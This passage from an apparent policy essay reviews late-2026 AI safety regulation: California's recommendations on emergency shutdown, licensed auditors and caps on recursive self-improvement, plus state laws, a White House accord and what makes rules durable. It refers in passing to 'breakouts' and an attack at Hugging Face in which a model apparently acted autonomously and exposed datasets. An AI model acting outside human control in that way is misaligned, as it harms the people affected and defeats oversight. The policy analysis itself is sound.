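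The state published the recommendations on November 18. They would restore much of what California had vetoed or cut:

| Subject | Earlier fate | Recommendation of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Vetoed with SB 1047, then cut from SB 53 | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | Vetoed with SB 1047 | Labs must show they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
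| Incident reports | 72 hours in SB 1047, generally 15 days in SB 53 | 48 hours for critical incidents, and more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors dropped from SB 53 | Contractors and former employees protected |
| Standards | Each lab writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for all developers |

The most novel proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Labs would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Labs now choose and pay their own auditors. To keep auditors independent, the state would license them and might assign them to labs.

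None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him as saying that labs would earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises". Newsom made a similar promise of workable guardrails on the day he vetoed SB 1047, but the law that followed a year later had no shutdown requirement and did not require audits.

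The record of 2026 is mixed on whether lawmakers strengthen rules in time. Illinois went further than California before the breakouts, but its audits will start after them. California noticed the gap in SB 53 only after an incident that the law did not cover.

SB 1047 might have covered that incident. Its definition of a reportable event included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether an attack that exposed five datasets met that condition, but it would have had 72 hours to decide. The bill's audits would also have begun in January 2026. After the veto, though, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law, so this comparison counts more against the veto than against Wiener's decision to propose a weaker bill.

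### Four objections

Critics of starting with a weak law worry that it becomes the most any government will ask. New York is their best example, because Governor Hochul replaced the original RAISE Act with a lighter law based on California's SB 53. Without SB 53 she would have needed a different compromise, which might have been stronger. Illinois, however, started from the same text and added to it. The labs' position probably had much to do with the difference between the two states.

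A federal law could also freeze the rules at their present level. OpenAI wants states to agree on common safeguards that Congress can later turn into national law, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane writes that this "does not mean freezing requirements in place". A year earlier, he had asked California to let companies comply with federal or European arrangements instead of its own rules. Transformer reported at the time that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, suspected the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI has since supported more state bills, which counts against Brundage's suspicion. But if Congress adopted today's common text and barred the states from changing it, California could no longer close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

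On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord that could become a model for a weak federal law. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The outside auditors make it stricter than SB 53 on paper, but each company chooses its own controls and nobody can enforce the accord.

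Some critics suspect that established labs want rules that burden their rivals. OpenAI says its own new safeguards came at great cost and delay to its research. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says such costs could become a "moat" around large companies. OpenAI made the same argument against state rules in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

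The objection is weaker against SB 53 than it sounds, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A monitoring duty would mostly affect OpenAI's large competitors. The objection would become serious if lawmakers followed the November recommendation to set baseline standards for all developers without exempting small ones. Kimura also thought that the protections might be necessary whatever OpenAI's motives, and the merits of monitoring models during training don't depend on who proposes it.

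The hardest objection to answer is that California did not strengthen its rules until something went wrong. Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed the auditing bills, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The hack at Hugging Face did limited damage, but rules that are strengthened only after an incident are a poor defense against harms that are catastrophic the first time they occur.

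Even the sponsors of the state laws did not want to wait for more legislation. On September 4, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois act, asked the leading labs to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models, with independent verification. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener's office stresses that such a pact would not replace laws. But it would have to work without a law at first.

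### What protects a rule, and when the protection fails

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, as the revocation of Biden's order showed. But Colorado replaced its statute before it took effect, and the original RAISE Act seems to have been in force for about a week. The federal AI testing center survived the change of administration without a statute of its own by becoming useful to the new administration, which renamed it and narrowed its mission.

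A safety requirement is more likely to last if few companies think it will affect them. The EU's duties on a few model developers started on time, while its much broader duties on high-risk systems did not. A narrow rule usually has fewer opponents, and officials can enforce it with fewer people. But start-up founders fought SB 1047 even though its duties would not have applied directly to most of them.

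**Company support.** Support from labs helped SB 53 and the Illinois act to pass. It was not enough for SB 1047, which had cautious backing from Anthropic and open support from Musk. It was not essential in Europe, where the duties took effect even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Companies can also change their position, as when Anthropic's leaked federal draft would have overridden state duties that the company had helped to enact. A law is more likely to last if it does not depend on continued company support.

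**An agency with staff** helps a safety requirement last, because rules rarely have much effect if nobody has the job of enforcing them. New York's new office can write rules and charge the labs for its costs, so a legislature would find it harder to defund than an ordinary program. California shows that a determined official can sometimes enforce a law without such an office. Its Department of Justice had said that it could not carry out SB 53 without more staff and money, but Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, sent a subpoena on September 30 and sued within seven weeks. But that was one case, after a famous incident, and routine checks on a dozen frameworks need permanent staff.

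Labs gain less from lobbying a single governor when several states have similar laws, because if one state repealed its law, they would still have to comply with the others. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework. However, one act of Congress could override all three, and copying laws also spreads mistakes. New York and Illinois took their definitions from California, so their laws probably share at least part of the gap that left the Hugging Face attack unreported. Massachusetts, which is considering a bill with independent audits, still has time to avoid that gap.

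**Public attention.** Within two months, alarm over the breakouts brought Newsom back to the kill switch, which two years of argument about SB 1047 had not done. But attention is the least reliable protection, for the reason Patashnik gives. Majorities also favored SB 1047, to no effect. Lehane describes the policy window as open "for now", which is a good reason to use it to create things that outlast public attention, such as offices, budgets and qualified auditors.

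**Review dates.** SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year. So far, an executive order issued after a crisis has done more to reopen the law than that requirement has. In Colorado, opponents used the delay before the law took effect to replace it. The most important choice is whether a duty continues or expires if the legislature does nothing, because people who want to weaken a duty that expires only have to block its renewal, rather than win a vote to change it.

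Patashnik's research suggests that these protections work better in combination. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have the most of them. Only a new regulation can change these duties, they cover few companies, and they have a permanent office and a finished code of practice. Among binding duties on frontier developers, they are also the strictest to have kept their original timetable.

### When a rule should not last

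A safety rule should last only if it works. A government has good reason to end a rule if it never reduced the risk, if the risk has gone, or if a better rule has replaced it. The first reason justifies ending India's permission clause, because the ministry had no criteria for granting permission. The third may justify ending the AI Act's direct application to machinery, if the Commission writes comparable requirements into the machinery law. None of them justifies ending Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination, since nothing in the replacement law serves the same purpose.

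Some parts of a rule should change often. The threshold of 10^26 training operations, for example, will identify the most dangerous models less well each year, so keeping it fixed would weaken the duty it was meant to support. A legislature can put the duty in a statute and let an agency update the threshold, with the agency publishing its reasons and evidence.

If California gains the emergency power to shut a model down, officials may be tempted to keep the model off the market long after the danger has passed. An order with no end date would amount to the informal licensing that the federal government practiced in June 2026. Shutdown orders should expire unless a court extends them.

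A cap on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to write well. OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, partly to make later models safer. A cap that covered them could block useful safety work. But exempting everything under human supervision might make the cap useless, since a lab could keep a person nominally in charge of a process that nobody understands. Lawmakers will probably get the first definition wrong and need to correct it, but making it easier to correct would also make it easier for a later government to weaken.

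### The main measures in December 2026

The backers in this table are the people and organizations most closely associated with each measure, and many others supported or opposed it.

| Measure | Legal form | Main backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's advisory | Ministry advisory | IT ministry | Permission clause withdrawn, most of the rest kept |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Biden administration | Repealed |
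| SB 1047, California | Bill | Wiener, AI safety groups | Vetoed, parts revived as recommendations |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | EU regulation | European Parliament, Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | EU regulation | European Parliament, Commission | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | State statute | State legislature | Replaced by a narrower law that starts in January 2027 |
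| SB 53, California | State statute | Wiener, Anthropic | In force, with stronger duties recommended |
| RAISE Act, New York | State statute | Bores, Gounardes | Rewritten, with a new office from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | State statute | Didech, OpenAI, Anthropic | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | State statutes | State legislators, later OpenAI | Signed, with an auditor registry due by 2029 |
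| US order on model reviews | Executive order | Trump administration | In force, with an unpublished framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Trump, heads of leading AI companies | Signed, not legally binding |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | Newsom, Becerra | Awaiting legislation |
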